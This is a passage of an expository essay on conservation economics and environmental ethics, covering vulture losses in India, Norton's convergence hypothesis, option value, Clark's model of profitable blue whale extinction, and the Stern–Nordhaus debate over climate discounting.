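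The reanalysis has its own weaknesses. Low figures also tend to rise later through random fluctuation alone, and because the vulture districts started lower, the adjustment may have removed part of a real effect. Finding no effect in such noisy data is also weak evidence that there was none, and Dalvi and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out harm to health. They point out that rabies was declining nationally, but McCartney, in a published review of their paper, replies that the national trend is irrelevant because Frank and Sudarshan's argument depends only on a difference between districts. His main concern is that the death rates are not adjusted for age, so a district with an ageing population would seem to be getting less healthy. When Frank and Sudarshan control for age in their appendix, the effect is still 0.40 per 1,000, although that version leaves out state trends.

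Some rise in deaths seems likely, given the pattern with livestock, but the figure of 104,386 is far more precise than the evidence supports. The case for incinerating dead cows hardly depends on the exact number. Frank and Sudarshan put the cost of doing so across India at $768 million a year. At $665,000 a life, saving about 1,200 people a year, roughly 1% of the estimated toll, would justify that cost.

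Incinerators could weaken the human case for saving India's vultures, because people who can clear carcasses by machine no longer need birds to do it. So far they have been a poor substitute, since farmers have to haul dead cows to them, while vultures fly to the carcass. A modern incinerator in Delhi stood idle for years for lack of demand.

### Bats, insecticide and infant deaths

American farmers did find a substitute for bats, which eat insects that damage crops. Since the mid-2000s, a fungal disease called white-nose syndrome has killed huge numbers of bats. Frank (2024), in *The economic impacts of ecosystem disruptions*, found that farmers in counties where bats had died off compensated by using 31.1% more insecticide, and that infant mortality in those counties rose by 7.9%.

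If the insecticide caused those deaths, it replaced the bats well enough for farmers but harmed families nearby. An analyst who looked only at harvests would have judged the bats replaceable. As in India, the conclusion relies on comparing places, and something else may have changed in the same counties at the same time.

### Passmore and the convergence hypothesis

The Australian philosopher John Passmore argued in *Man's Responsibility for Nature* (1974) that ordinary morality is enough to condemn ecological destruction, without the new ethic other writers were calling for, in which nature counts for its own sake. His reason was that people already have duties not to poison their neighbours or ruin their descendants' prospects, and that most ecological destruction breaches them. If Frank and Sudarshan are even roughly right, the vultures are a good example, because people can object to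 a cattle drug that leads to thousands of human deaths without a theory about the moral standing of birds.

The American philosopher Bryan Norton turned this line of thought into a prediction, the convergence hypothesis, which he developed most fully in *Toward Unity among Environmentalists* (1991). As restated in *Convergence and Contextualism* (Norton 1997), the hypothesis is that someone who considers the full range of human values, present and future, will choose policies that a supporter of "a consistent and reasonable nonanthropocentrism" can also accept. Nonanthropocentrism here covers sentientism, biocentrism and ecocentrism. The two sides may support the same policy for different reasons, so one can oppose diclofenac for the sake of children and the other for the sake of vultures.

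Whether human and ecological interests converge depends largely on what "the full range of human values" includes. Norton counts what people might learn from spiders' webs and the experience of hearing wolves in the wild. He defends laws that would make Norwegian sheep farmers put up with wolves because he thinks their descendants would otherwise lose something precious. Rolston, in *Converging versus Reconstituting Environmental Ethics*, thinks that a list this broad can absorb any counterexample. He objects that Norton's account gives the wolves themselves no value and places it all in the shiver his grandchildren feel when they hear howling from their sleeping bags. He also doubts that the two sides are moving towards each other. He thinks nonanthropocentrists persuade anthropocentrists to want wolves, and anthropocentrists then conclude that they had always wanted them.

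Lead shot is a harder case for Norton. Ducks and geese swallow spent pellets from the bottom of ponds, and two to three million a year were dying of lead poisoning. Ducks breed quickly, so their total number hardly changed and hunters lost almost nothing. Steel shot cost slightly more and wore out guns a little faster. American federal agencies still came to require it for hunting waterfowl, and Rolston credits people who cared about the ducks' suffering. A defender of Norton could count those people's distress as a human interest, but it came from their belief that ducks matter in themselves. A society of consistent anthropocentrists would have had much less of that distress to count.

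Steverson (1995), in *Contextualism and Norton's Convergence Hypothesis*, objects that Norton's method of setting policy would give species less protection than nonanthropocentrists want. As part of his argument, he imagines a world in which biologists know nearly everything about every species. People there could presumably identify the species they don't need, and would have no human-centred reason to save them. Norton answered that his hypothesis is an empirical claim about policies in the real world, so an imaginary world cannot refute it. (By the same reasoning, the philosophers' story of the last person on Earth could not refute it either.) He added that saving every species in every situation is very hard to defend.

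His reply is sound up to a point, but it makes the two sides' agreement depend partly on ignorance, which research reduces. The methods that revealed a hidden benefit from vultures could equally show that some other species benefits no one. An empirical claim must also be able to turn out false, and Norton's could not if he were free to call every nonanthropocentrist who rejected a policy unreasonable. Rolston quotes a more modest version, in which the interests of people and other species "usually converge". He agrees, but adds that they often do not.

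Laura Westra, a philosopher who puts the integrity of ecosystems first, argued in 1997 that Norton's approach fails in difficult cases. If she is right, the two sides disagree in the cases where policy-makers most need guidance.

Katie McShane accepts that anthropocentrists and nonanthropocentrists will favour similar policies, but she still prefers nonanthropocentrism because it allows people a deeper emotional commitment to nature. Norton (2008), in *Convergence, Noninstrumental Value and the Semantics of 'Love'*, answers that her argument works only against a strong anthropocentrism that he never held, and that a moderate anthropocentrist can love a forest or feel awe at it. These feelings affect ecological damage only if they change what people do, and Rolston thinks they do. Tourist income now helps sustain Chitwan National Park in Nepal, but he thinks the park would probably not exist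 if groups such as the World Wildlife Fund had not wanted to save its tigers and other endangered animals for their own sake.

### Are keystone species typical?

A keystone species is one whose removal has an unusually large effect on its ecosystem. The ecologist Robert Paine introduced the term in 1969, after removing the starfish from a stretch of rocky shore and watching mussels crowd out many of the other species. Frank and Sudarshan recommend focusing conservation and research on keystone species, since no government can prevent every extinction.

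That is sensible advice for a planner who cares about people, but economists who follow it will mainly study species whose loss they expect to have large effects, so their results will be a poor guide to species in general. Frank and Sudarshan count 477 vertebrate species that have died out in the wild since 1900, and only a few studies measure how much the loss of a particular species harms people. Frank co-wrote both the vulture and bat studies.

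Rare species are especially unlikely to provide much of a service, because there are so few of them. The usefulness of India's vultures depended on there being tens of millions of birds, and it had largely gone by 2000, although the species still survived. The few thousand vultures left today clear hardly any carcasses. A planner who considered only current services would have paid a great deal to keep the first 40 million birds and next to nothing to keep the last few thousand. An ecocentrist would care most about the last few thousand, because once they die the species are extinct.

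A species' usefulness also depends on the society around it. Vultures would save few lives in a country that already sends its dead cattle to rendering plants.

Rolston's example of a species with no obvious use is the Delhi Sands flower-loving fly, which stood in the way of a hospital in California and of an industrial development with 20,000 jobs. American law can protect such a species whatever the cost. Rolston predicts that Norton would defend the fly by appealing to people's birthright to hear it buzz, and doubts that this would persuade many voters. He believes that many of the world's five or ten million species are of little or no use to people. This is plausible, but it is a guess, because nobody has checked more than a tiny fraction of them.

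Existence value could fill part of the gap, but it tends to favour attractive animals. Charles Darwin called a vulture he saw from the *Beagle* "disgusting", and Frank and Sudarshan contrast vultures with the tigers and pandas in conservation campaigns. A planner who relied on public affection would have overlooked vultures and would probably overlook most flies.

Helping people sometimes harms wildlife. Malaria once made the lowlands of Nepal too dangerous for people to live in year-round. After a mid-twentieth-century campaign against mosquitoes, hundreds of thousands of settlers moved in, cleared forests and poached animals. A human-centred planner would have been right to get rid of malaria, even knowing that this would harm tigers. Careful management could have limited the damage, as the park at Chitwan later did in part, but no policy would have been best for both people and the forest.

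### Ignorance and irreversible loss

A planner who cares only about people still has a reason to save species with no known use, because one of them may turn out to matter as much as the vultures did. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed how to account for that possibility when a loss is irreversible.

Suppose, in an invented example, that a marsh holds the only population of a certain beetle. Draining the marsh would earn £10 million in the present period and another £10 million in the next. There is a 25% chance that the beetle will be worth £60 million to people in the next period, perhaps as the source of a medicine, and a 75% chance that it will be worth nothing. Biologists will know which by the time the next period starts. Leaving out discounting, the planner's choices are:

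| Decision | If the beetle is useless (75%) | If the beetle is valuable (25%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drain now | £20m | £20m | £20m |
| Never drain | £0 | £60m | £15m |
| Wait, then decide | £10m | £60m | £22.5m |

A planner who considers only draining now or never draining will drain, because £20 million is more than £15 million. Waiting is better than either. It gives up £10 million in the first period, but lets the planner keep the marsh if the beetle is valuable and drain it if not. Being able to decide later, with better information, adds £7.5 million to the value of leaving the marsh alone for now. Economists call this an option value (or a quasi-option value, to distinguish it from an older use of the term).

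The argument for waiting depends on the loss being irreversible and on somebody studying the beetle in time. If the planner could drain the marsh and later restore it at no cost, beetles included, draining at once would be the best choice, with an expected value of £32.5 million. Draining now is also the best choice if no biologist studies the beetle, because the planner would learn nothing by waiting.

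In India the information came only after nearly all the vultures had died. In 1994 nobody had thought of the danger, so a planner could not have assigned it a probability. Option value therefore supports general precautions more than a calculation for each species. Frank and Sudarshan suggest testing new chemicals on keystone species before farmers use them. They admit that this is easier to see in hindsight, but such a test might well have prevented the collapse. Regular counts of common animals would also have helped, since a national vulture count could have revealed the decline some years earlier.

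The surviving vultures do little for people now, but they have option value because they are the only birds from which India could rebuild the population if farmers stopped using diclofenac. A human-centred planner therefore has a reason to care about the last few thousand.

The same reasoning is much weaker for species that are very unlikely to prove useful. If the beetle had one chance in 1,000 of being valuable, waiting would be worthwhile only if that value exceeded about £10 billion. Such values are possible, since the estimated damage from losing the vultures is several times as large every year, but a planner could hardly assume one for every beetle. Delay can also harm people irreversibly. If the project is a hospital, some patients may die while the biologists work.

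Under Arrow and Fisher's argument, Norton's two sides agree in more cases, though often only for a time. Three times out of four, the biologists in the example report that the beetle is useless, and the human-centred planner then drains the marsh. An ecocentrist would object for the same reason as before.

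## The blue whale: when the most profitable plan is extinction

A species may also disappear because it is useful. Whalers hunted the blue whale for its oil, and by the 1960s they had killed nearly all of those in the Antarctic. Economists usually blamed such losses on open access and expected a single owner to do better, as the owner in the cod illustration does. In *The Economics of Overexploitation* (1973), Colin Clark showed that an owner who has no rivals and knows exactly how fast whales breed may still make the most money by killing every one of them. Clark's work became the framework for most later analysis of extinction, according to *The Economics of Extinction Revisited and Revised* (Swanson, 1994).

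### The Antarctic hunt

Clark's owner never existed, because any country that could afford a whaling fleet could send one. From 1925, ships hauled whales aboard in the Antarctic and processed them at sea. Wacker (1987) reports in *Über die ökonomische Nutzung der antarktischen Bartenwale*, a German study of the economics of the hunt, that blue whales fell from two thirds of the Antarctic catch between 1928 and 1936 to just under 5% in 1956–57.

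The International Whaling Commission (IWC), which the whaling countries set up under a 1946 treaty, limited the Antarctic catch to 16,000 "blue whale units" a year. One unit was one blue whale, two fin whales, two and a half humpbacks or six sei whales. The system did not protect any particular species. Once blue whales were scarce, the fleets went after fin whales, but they could still kill any blue whale they came across at little extra cost.

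A first attempt to protect blue whales failed in 1954 because the United States, the Soviet Union and Japan opposed it, and the commission did not fully protect the whales until 1965. Fleet owners had a strong reason to keep whaling in the meantime, because a factory ship needed about 20 years of work to repay its cost and was of little use for anything else.

### Whales as an investment

Suppose the Antarctic can support 150,000 blue whales, and that a small population grows by 5% a year, with the rate falling as the population grows, as it does for the cod. To isolate the effect of interest, suppose also that whales cost nothing to catch and always sell for the same price. The largest catch the owner can sustain is then 1,875 whales a year, from a stock of 75,000. But the owner could instead kill those 75,000 whales and invest the proceeds at 5%. The interest would be worth 3,750 whales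 a year for ever, twice the sustainable catch.

Keeping a smaller stock, which grows faster in percentage terms, doesn't change the answer. A stock of 10,000 whales grows by 467 a year, while the money from selling them would earn the equivalent of 500 whales a year.

To find the best stock in general, let G(S) be the yearly growth of a stock of S whales, p the price of a whale, and c(S) the cost of catching one, which falls as whales become more plentiful. An owner who takes exactly the growth each year earns

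yearly profit = [p − c(S)] × G(S)

Now suppose that the owner kills one extra whale. This brings in p − c(S) at once, which earns r × [p − c(S)] a year if r is the discount rate, here the return on other investments. But the stock is then one whale smaller for good, which lowers the yearly profit in two ways. Growth falls by G′(S), the amount that one more whale adds to it. Every later catch also costs slightly more, by an amount h(S). The yearly loss is therefore G′(S) × [p − c(S)] + h(S) × G(S). The owner gains by killing extra whales until the loss equals the interest. Dividing both by p − c(S), the margin on each whale, gives the rule:

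G′(S) + h(S) × G(S) / [p − c(S)] = r

The first term is the return from breeding, and the second is the saving in harvest cost from a larger stock. If whales cost nothing to catch, the second term is zero. The first term is g × (1 − 2S/K), where S is the stock, g is the growth rate of a small stock and K is the largest stock the sea can support. This term can't exceed g, so once the discount rate reaches g, no stock of whales is worth keeping.

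Falling costs give the owner a second reason to keep whales. Suppose that the price only just covers the cost of catching the last whale, and that the margin rises in proportion to the stock. The second term is then g × (1 − S/K), and the rule becomes

g × (2 − 3S/K) = r

When the stock is tiny, one more whale is worth g through breeding and another g through cheaper catches, so extinction pays only if the discount rate reaches 2g. Clark showed that cost savings can't raise the threshold further, provided that the price covers the cost of the last whale and that costs don't fall faster and faster as the stock grows. With 5% growth and room for 150,000 whales, the owner would keep:

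| Discount rate | Whales kept if catching them costs nothing | Whales kept if the margin rises with the stock |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| 1% | 60,000 | 90,000 |
| 3% | 30,000 | 70,000 |
| 5% | 0 | 50,000 |
| 8% | 0 | 20,000 |
| 10% | 0 | 0 |

Clark's own figures make extinction less likely to be the most profitable plan. Struben's *Decision rules and assumptions in overexploitation of renewable resources* quotes him as putting the whales' maximum growth at about 10% a year and concluding that extinction would follow at any discount rate above twice that. (His model moves in yearly steps, so the exact threshold is 1.10² − 1, or 21%.) With 10% growth and no costs, an owner who discounts at 5% would keep 37,500 whales and catch about 2,800 a year. Still assuming no costs, killing them all at a 5% discount rate would be the most profitable plan only if whales bred about half as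 fast as Clark thought.

Wacker uses a growth rate of 4%, based on an estimate of the Antarctic whales' recovery after 1965, and calculates that extinction becomes the most profitable plan when the required return exceeds 8.16%. Branch, Matsuoka and Miyashita (2004), in *Evidence for Increases in Antarctic Blue Whales Based on Bayesian Modelling*, later estimated a growth rate of 7.3% from sightings, with a 95% range of 1.4% to 11.6%, but thought that a rate nearer 4% fitted the animal's biology better. A whaling company could easily have wanted a return of more than 8%. Wacker points out that uncertainty about future prices and regulations raises the required return, because a whale left in the sea may be worth less next year or be off limits.

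### Harvest costs, prices and the size of the stock

Clark's result holds only if the last whale is worth catching. In the Gordon–Schaefer model, catching costs rise as the stock shrinks, so even an owner who cares nothing for the future stops at the break-even stock. Sinn (1982), in *The Economic Theory of Species Extinction*, made this point against the economist Vernon Smith, whose model seemed to imply that any species that bred slowly enough would go extinct. Sinn acknowledged that Clark had stated the condition openly.

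He also conceded that the protection can fail. Animals that gather in large groups may stay cheap to catch even when few are left, as the shoaling cod did, and the break-even stock may be too small to sustain itself. Blue whales were also at risk from the hunt for fin whales. Searching the Southern Ocean for the last few blue whales alone would have been ruinously expensive, but ships already searching for fin whales could find them at little extra cost.

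The fixed price is another weak point. Wacker defends it by arguing that extra whale oil would hardly move the price because buyers had substitutes for most whale products. But he also reports that excessive catches around 1930 glutted the whale oil market, and prices fell so far that almost no expeditions sailed in the 1931–32 season.

If the price falls as sales rise, whether the whales survive depends on how many there are at the start. Suppose that profits are highest when the owner sells 1,500 whales a year, because selling more would depress the price too much. A stock of 75,000 whales, which can replace 1,875 a year, would survive even an owner who cared only about this year's profit, but a stock of 10,000 would not. Cropper and colleagues (1979), in *The Optimal Extinction of a Renewable Natural Resource*, proved more generally that when profits don't rise in proportion to the catch,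 a discount rate above the species' growth rate makes extinction the best plan only if the initial stock is small. With a large enough stock, extinction may not pay even at an infinite discount rate.

This is less reassuring than it sounds, because open access had already made the stock of blue whales very small. *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources* (Cropper, 1988) found that an owner who takes over a species only just above its minimum viable number may do best to drive it extinct, even at a low discount rate. The stock would grow so slowly at first that any worthwhile catch would be too far in the future to justify waiting. An owner who acquired the Antarctic whales in 1965 might therefore have killed them all, even if they would have conserved them in 1900.

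Allen and Keay (2004), in *Saving the Whales*, tested the idea on an older hunt by asking whether a regulator who wanted only to maximise the profits of the early Dutch whaling industry would have saved the bowhead whale of the eastern Arctic. Under the usual assumptions of fisheries models, the regulator would have saved the whales and made the whalers richer, but Allen and Keay consider those assumptions implausible. Under assumptions closer to the historical record, no regulation could have both raised profits and preserved the stock. Any reconstruction of a trade that began four centuries ago is rough, but this one supports Clark's main point.

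Maximising profit does not mean extinction for every whale species. For the minke whale of the north-east Atlantic, Conrad and Bjorndal (1991), in *Economics And The Resumption Of Commercial Whaling*, calculated that the most profitable stock would be 51,000 to 59,000 animals, with a yearly catch of 1,600 to 1,750. This held even when they assumed high prices and efficient boats.

### Moving on to the next species

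As blue whales became scarce, whalers stayed in business by hunting fin whales and then the smaller sei and sperm whales. In the 1930–31 season they killed some 43,000 whales for 3.5 million barrels of oil, according to Sports Illustrated's *When a Race Breathes No More* (1970). In 1966–67 they killed 52,000 for 1.5 million barrels. The switch to smaller species cut the average yield from 81 barrels per whale to 29.

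Taylor and Weder (2023), in *On the Economics of Extinction and Mass Extinctions*, describe the same pattern in sharks and call its cause demand concentration. When one species becomes scarce, its buyers turn to the species that remain. The catch of each species booms and collapses, but the total catch can stay high for a long time and hide these collapses. In their model, the slowest breeders die out first. Extinctions then become less frequent, because the surviving species breed faster and can withstand more hunting. But if habitat is also shrinking, the survivors replace their losses more slowly, and several species may die out close together.

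New demand can start the process suddenly. The American bison had already been losing habitat when a new tanning method created a market for raw hides, and its numbers fell dramatically. Sharks became much more valuable as rising incomes in Asia allowed more people to afford shark fin soup. Taylor and Weder also find that governments were slow to respond. The main international indices of wildlife decline had shown that sharks were in danger long before the treaty on trade in endangered species protected them, and that protection was weak.

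Someone who owned only the blue whales would ignore most of this, because when killing them off puts more pressure on fin whales, the cost falls on whoever owns the fin whales. Substitutes can do harm or good. Vegetable oils made whaling less profitable and helped to end it, while fin whales kept the fleets at sea, where they could still catch the last blue whales.

### Adding the value of living whales

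So far a whale has counted only as a carcass, but a human-centred objective also has to count its existence value. Wacker shows in a footnote how to include it, by adding a yearly benefit that depends on the number of living whales. If v(S) is what everybody together would pay each year for one more living whale, the rule becomes

G′(S) + [h(S) × G(S) + v(S)] / [p − c(S)] = r

If whales cost nothing to catch, the new term is v(S)/p, the yearly value of a living whale as a fraction of the price of a dead one. Suppose a dead whale fetches £20,000, whales breed at 5% and the discount rate is 8%. An owner interested only in profit would kill them all. A planner who includes existence value will keep at least some if the last few whales are worth more than £600 each a year, because £600 is 3% of the price, the difference between the discount rate and the breeding rate. If every whale is worth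 £1,000 a year alive, the planner keeps 30,000. At £2,600 the planner stops whaling. These sums are small when a whole population shares them, since a million people could provide £1,000 a year for one whale by giving a tenth of a penny each.

Conservation can thus be the best plan even at discount rates far above a species' growth rate. Olson and Roy (1996), in *On Conservation of Renewable Resources with Stock-Dependent Return and Nonconcave Production*, prove this for a general benefit from the living stock, such as cheaper harvests or the satisfaction of preserving a species. In one of their examples, a hypothetical species never grows by more than about 30% a year. At a discount rate of 45%, the best plan conserves the species if its stock starts large but wipes it out if the stock starts small.

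However, existence value may protect only a small population. Many people care that blue whales survive but have no view on whether there should be 5,000 or 100,000. For them, v(S) is high when the species is nearly extinct and close to zero once it is safe. In the example, keeping 5,000 whales would cost a net £3.2 million a year: £8 million in lost interest, less £4.8 million from selling the yearly growth. A planner serving these people would pay that and kill the other 145,000. An ecocentrist would want to keep many more for the sake of the Southern Ocean's ecosystem.

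### Surveys and markets

The standard way to measure existence value is contingent valuation, in which researchers ask people how much they would pay, often through higher taxes, for a specific conservation measure. Respondents may exaggerate, and few have ever thought about how much money a whale is worth to them.

A more troubling problem is that the answers may hardly depend on how much nature is at stake. In Exxon-funded research for *Measuring Natural Resource Damages with Contingent Valuation* (1993), Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups what their households would pay to stop birds drowning in oil ponds. The average answer was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. Respondents seem to have been expressing concern about birds in general. Exxon had an interest in discrediting such surveys after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, but the finding is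 hard to dismiss. That same year, a panel led by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow advised the American government that carefully designed surveys could still give courts a reasonable starting point for assessing damages.

Surveys can probably show that people want blue whales to survive, but not how many whales they want. The rule requires v(S), the value of one more whale, and people who give the same answer for 2,000 birds as for 200,000 can't provide it. Whether to let the species die out is an easier question. Suppose that 50 million households say they would pay £10 a year to prevent it. Even if they exaggerate a hundredfold, the true total is £5 million, which is more than the £3.2 million it costs to keep 5,000 whales.

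Real payments might be better evidence. Clark and his colleague Roland Lamberson suggested in 1982 that countries could divide up a whaling quota and trade their shares, and three other researchers revived the idea in *Nature* about thirty years later. Conservationists could then buy whales and leave them alive. Cherfas reports in *The price of whales* that Greenpeace called the plan abhorrent, while the economist Martin Smith feared that a smaller legal catch would raise the price of whale meat and encourage poaching. Such a market would also understate existence value, the opposite error from surveys, because anyone can take pleasure in the survival of whales that somebody else has paid for. Most people would therefore contribute less than the whales are worth to them, or nothing.

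Some people value whaling itself, as a livelihood or a tradition, and a planner concerned with everyone's welfare has to count their interests too. Conrad and Bjorndal would let the voters of each country decide whether to allow whaling, as long as no stock is in danger of extinction.

### Profit and welfare

An owner who maximises profit ignores existence value because nobody pays for it, and may also use a higher discount rate than a planner would. At the British government's current rate of 3%, the owner in the first column of the table would keep 30,000 whales, compared with none at 5%.

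The owner in the first example does not choose extinction out of impatience. Killing 75,000 whales and investing the money produces the equivalent of 3,750 whales every year for ever, so people living in 2200 also get twice as much as they would from whaling. If whales are worth only what they sell for, and the money really does earn 5% for ever, even a planner with no pure time preference, who gives future people full weight, should choose extinction. This case for extinction depends on someone investing the proceeds for the benefit of later generations, which whaling companies had no duty to do, and on other goods making up for the loss of whales. Clark's argument is therefore partly about treating nature as replaceable. The new investment may also do damage. Cherfas suggests that the money might go into razing tropical forests.

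Growing scarcity would weaken the case for extinction. If the owner expects the price of whales to rise by 2% a year relative to other goods, each whale left in the sea gains that 2% in value on top of what it adds by breeding. An owner with a discount rate of 5% then behaves like one with a rate of 3%, and again keeps 30,000 whales. The price of whale oil instead fell as vegetable oils replaced it, which gave whalers a reason to catch whales sooner.

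Clark's result still shows that ownership alone can't be relied on to protect slow-breeding animals. Removing the rivals would have saved the cod but might not have saved the whales. However, the result counts only people's interest in oil and meat, so it doesn't show that maximising human welfare would have destroyed the blue whale. If their interest in living whales is also counted, valuing it at even quite small sums is enough to favour keeping the species. The danger is greater for animals that breed slowly, sell for a lot and have few admirers, as many sharks do. A philosopher could still object that the whale's survival shouldn't depend on its admirers, and Richard Routley used the blue whale to make that kind of objection in the same year as Clark's paper.

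### The whaling moratorium

In the early 1970s Japan blocked a proposal for a ten-year halt to whaling, arguing that the science didn't justify it. From 1975 the IWC instead aimed to hold each stock near the size that gives the maximum sustainable yield, and closed the hunt for any stock more than 10% below that size. In 1982 its members voted to suspend all commercial whaling from the 1985–86 season. The moratorium cost most countries very little, because many no longer had a whaling industry to protect. The British and Dutch had sold their Antarctic fleets in the 1960s, and Norway had stopped whaling there in 1968.

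Norway and Iceland continued to set their own quotas, and Japan left the commission in 2019 to resume commercial whaling in its own waters. Libecap, in *The Politics of Whales*, puts the documented catch at about 2,000 whales a year, including those that the IWC allows indigenous communities to take. These hunts do not target blue whales. According to the biologist Clapham, many whale populations seemed to be recovering well by 2016.

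The blue whale is much further from recovery than most other whales. The International Union for Conservation of Nature listed the species as endangered on its Red List in 2018, with 5,000 to 15,000 mature animals worldwide and numbers rising. It lists the Antarctic subspecies separately as critically endangered. Branch and his colleagues estimate that the Antarctic had 239,000 blue whales before whaling began, 360 in 1973 and 1,700 in 1996. Even if this population kept growing at 7.3% a year, it would not return to its original size until the 2060s.

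## Climate policy: how much should future people's losses count?

In October 2006 the economist Nicholas Stern advised the British government that the world should cut greenhouse gas emissions sharply and immediately. His report, the Stern Review, estimated the harm from unchecked climate change at 5% to 20% of world output every year, forever, and the cost of avoiding the worst of it at about 1%. William Nordhaus of Yale University, whose DICE model is one of the most widely used economic models of the climate, replied within weeks that governments should begin with modest cuts and increase them over the century. The Stern Review valued the damage from an extra tonne of carbon dioxide at about $85, roughly ten times Nordhaus's figure.

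Stern and Nordhaus both wanted to maximise the welfare of present and future people, and neither included a separate term for animals or ecosystems. In *A Review of the Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, Nordhaus (2007) traced their disagreement to Stern's near-zero pure time preference, combined with a particular welfare function. When he put similar assumptions into his own model, the recommended carbon tax rose about tenfold.

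### The Ramsey rule

In 1928 Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher, asked how much of its income a nation should save. Economists derive the discount rate on money from his answer, in what they call the Ramsey rule:

r = δ + θ × g

Here δ is pure time preference, g is the yearly growth in consumption per person, and θ, as in the welfare function, sets how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If consumption grows by 2% a year, people will be 7.2 times as rich in a century. An extra dollar will then do them about a seventh as much good as it does people today if θ is 1, and about a fiftieth as much if θ is 2.

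The table shows the present value of a $1 million loss in 100 years under each man's assumptions, and how it changes if their rates of pure time preference are swapped.

| | δ | θ | g | Discount rate | Present value of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | $249,000 |
| Stern, with Nordhaus's δ | 1.5% | 1 | 1.3% | 2.8% | $63,000 |
| Nordhaus, with Stern's δ | 0.1% | 2 | 2% | 4.1% | $18,000 |
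| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% | $4,700 |

Stern would therefore spend up to $249,000 today to prevent the loss, and Nordhaus would refuse to spend $5,000.

Pure time preference accounts for only 1.4 of the 4.1 percentage points between the two rates, although people often describe the dispute as being about whether future people matter. The rest arises because Nordhaus expects people a century from now to be about twice as rich as Stern expects, and his higher θ makes him less willing to ask relatively poor people today to make sacrifices for them. A planner who accepted Nordhaus's growth forecast and θ but gave everyone's welfare equal weight would still value the loss at only $18,000.

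Nordhaus's earlier work used quite different parameters. According to the Cambridge economist Partha Dasgupta (2006), it set δ at 3% a year, declining to about 1% over 300 years, and θ at 1. With 2% growth, that gives an initial discount rate of 5%, close to his later 5.5%. The rate hardly changed because Nordhaus chose the parameters to match the return people actually earn on investments, and many combinations of δ and θ match that return.

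A broader objective would not have avoided the dispute, because a pure time preference of 1.5% a year would also give a polar bear's welfare in 2126 23% of the weight of the same welfare today.

### The case for equal weight

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick argued that, from an impartial point of view, the date at which people live cannot affect the value of their happiness. Ramsey agreed, calling it "ethically indefensible" to discount later enjoyments relative to earlier ones, and attributed this habit to a weak imagination.

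Derek Parfit pointed out in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that discounting welfare at 5% a year makes one death next year count for more than a billion deaths in 500 years. Few people would accept such a discount for deaths 500 miles away, and Parfit thought distance in time was no more relevant than distance in space. He also argued that the usual reasons for discounting, such as that distant effects are often less certain and later people may be richer, concern uncertainty and wealth rather than time itself. An analyst can allow for each of these directly, and the Ramsey rule already does so for wealth.

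Stern accepted this reasoning. His 0.1% rate allows for the chance that humanity dies out and nobody is there to suffer the loss. Even this small rate implies a nearly 10% chance that humanity will be extinct within a century.

### Market rates

Nordhaus's main argument for a higher rate is that money spent on the climate could be invested elsewhere. Suppose that preventing the million-dollar loss would cost $10,000 today. If the same $10,000 earned 5.5% a year for a century, it would grow to $2.1 million, enough to compensate the victims twice over. Even a planner with no pure time preference should then prefer the investment. As with the proceeds from the blue whales, the argument holds only if somebody actually invests the money for later generations and money can make up for their loss.

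It is also unclear which market return to use. Freeman and Groom report that in June 2026 inflation-protected British government bonds yielded between 1.7% and 2.2% a year, depending on their term. At 2%, the $10,000 would grow to only $72,000, and preventing the loss would be a much better choice. Shares have earned far more than bonds, but they are risky and do worst in bad times. A high return is therefore the right comparison for climate policy only if climate policy carries similar risks.

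Climate policy may well be worth most if the economy does badly. Stern (2013), in *Ethics, Equity and the Economics of Climate Change*, criticised other economists for overlooking problems with market information and paying too little attention to how large the damage might be. If severe climate change made consumption shrink by 1% a year (g = −1%), Nordhaus's own parameters would give a discount rate of −0.5%. A future loss would then count for more than the same loss today, because the people bearing it would be poorer than we are.

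Weitzman (2007), in *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, was sceptical of Stern's low rate, but thought that economists were much less sure of the right rate than the debate suggested. This uncertainty is itself a reason to use a lower rate for the distant future. If 1.4% and 5.5% are equally likely to be right, the expected present value of the million-dollar loss is halfway between $249,000 and $4,700, or about $127,000. A single rate of 2.1% would give the same answer, which is lower than the 3.45% average of the two rates. Over longer periods the equivalent rate falls closer to 1.4%, because the loss discounted at 5.5% adds almost nothing to the average. Weitzman concluded that Stern might be right for the wrong reasons, because the best case for acting quickly was the small chance of a catastrophe.

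### How much would equal weight demand?

If future people count fully, there may be no limit to what the present generation should give up for them. The economist Tjalling Koopmans showed this problem, and Kenneth Arrow later restated it. If a sacrifice today would produce a tiny gain in welfare every year for ever, then with no pure time preference the gains add up to infinity and outweigh almost any sacrifice. Each later generation would face the same choice, so every generation would have to live in poverty for the benefit of its successors.

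Stern's 0.1% rate avoids the infinity, but it still values a permanent gain in welfare at 1,000 times its yearly amount. In his best-known example of this, quoted in the Cato Institute's *Nordhaus vs. Stern*, Nordhaus imagined a "wrinkle" in the climate that would cost 0.01% of world output every year from 2200 onwards. By his calculation, Stern's method would justify paying 15% of a year's world consumption, about $7 trillion, to remove it today. A simplified calculation with Stern's parameters gives about 8%, because 0.01% times 1,000 is 10%, and the wait of nearly 200 years reduces that by about a fifth. Either figure seems far too much to pay for a trivial problem affecting people who will probably be much richer. Nordhaus's own parameters would justify paying about $150 million.

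Dasgupta used the Ramsey rule itself to show how much saving Stern's parameters could demand. Suppose that every investment earns 4% a year and that investment is the only source of growth. The economy then grows at 4% times the share of income that people save. The planner should keep raising that share until the discount rate equals the return on investment, which gives

share of income saved = (4% − δ) / (θ × 4%)

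With Stern's parameters, the planner should save 3.9/4, or 97.5%, of income. No government could ask people to live on a fortieth of their income. But with δ still at 0.1%, the required saving falls to 49% at θ = 2 and about 33% at θ = 3, because a higher θ gives less weight to extra income for descendants who are already rich. Nordhaus's parameters give 31%. Technical progress reduces the required saving further, as it makes later generations richer whether or not anyone saves. Extreme saving rates are therefore a better argument against combining a near-zero δ with a θ of 1 than against giving future people equal weight.

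### Special duties to the living

Arrow concluded instead that people may give their own generation somewhat more weight than later ones. He thought it reasonable to treat all generations alike, but also thought that no generation was morally obliged to make such heavy sacrifices.

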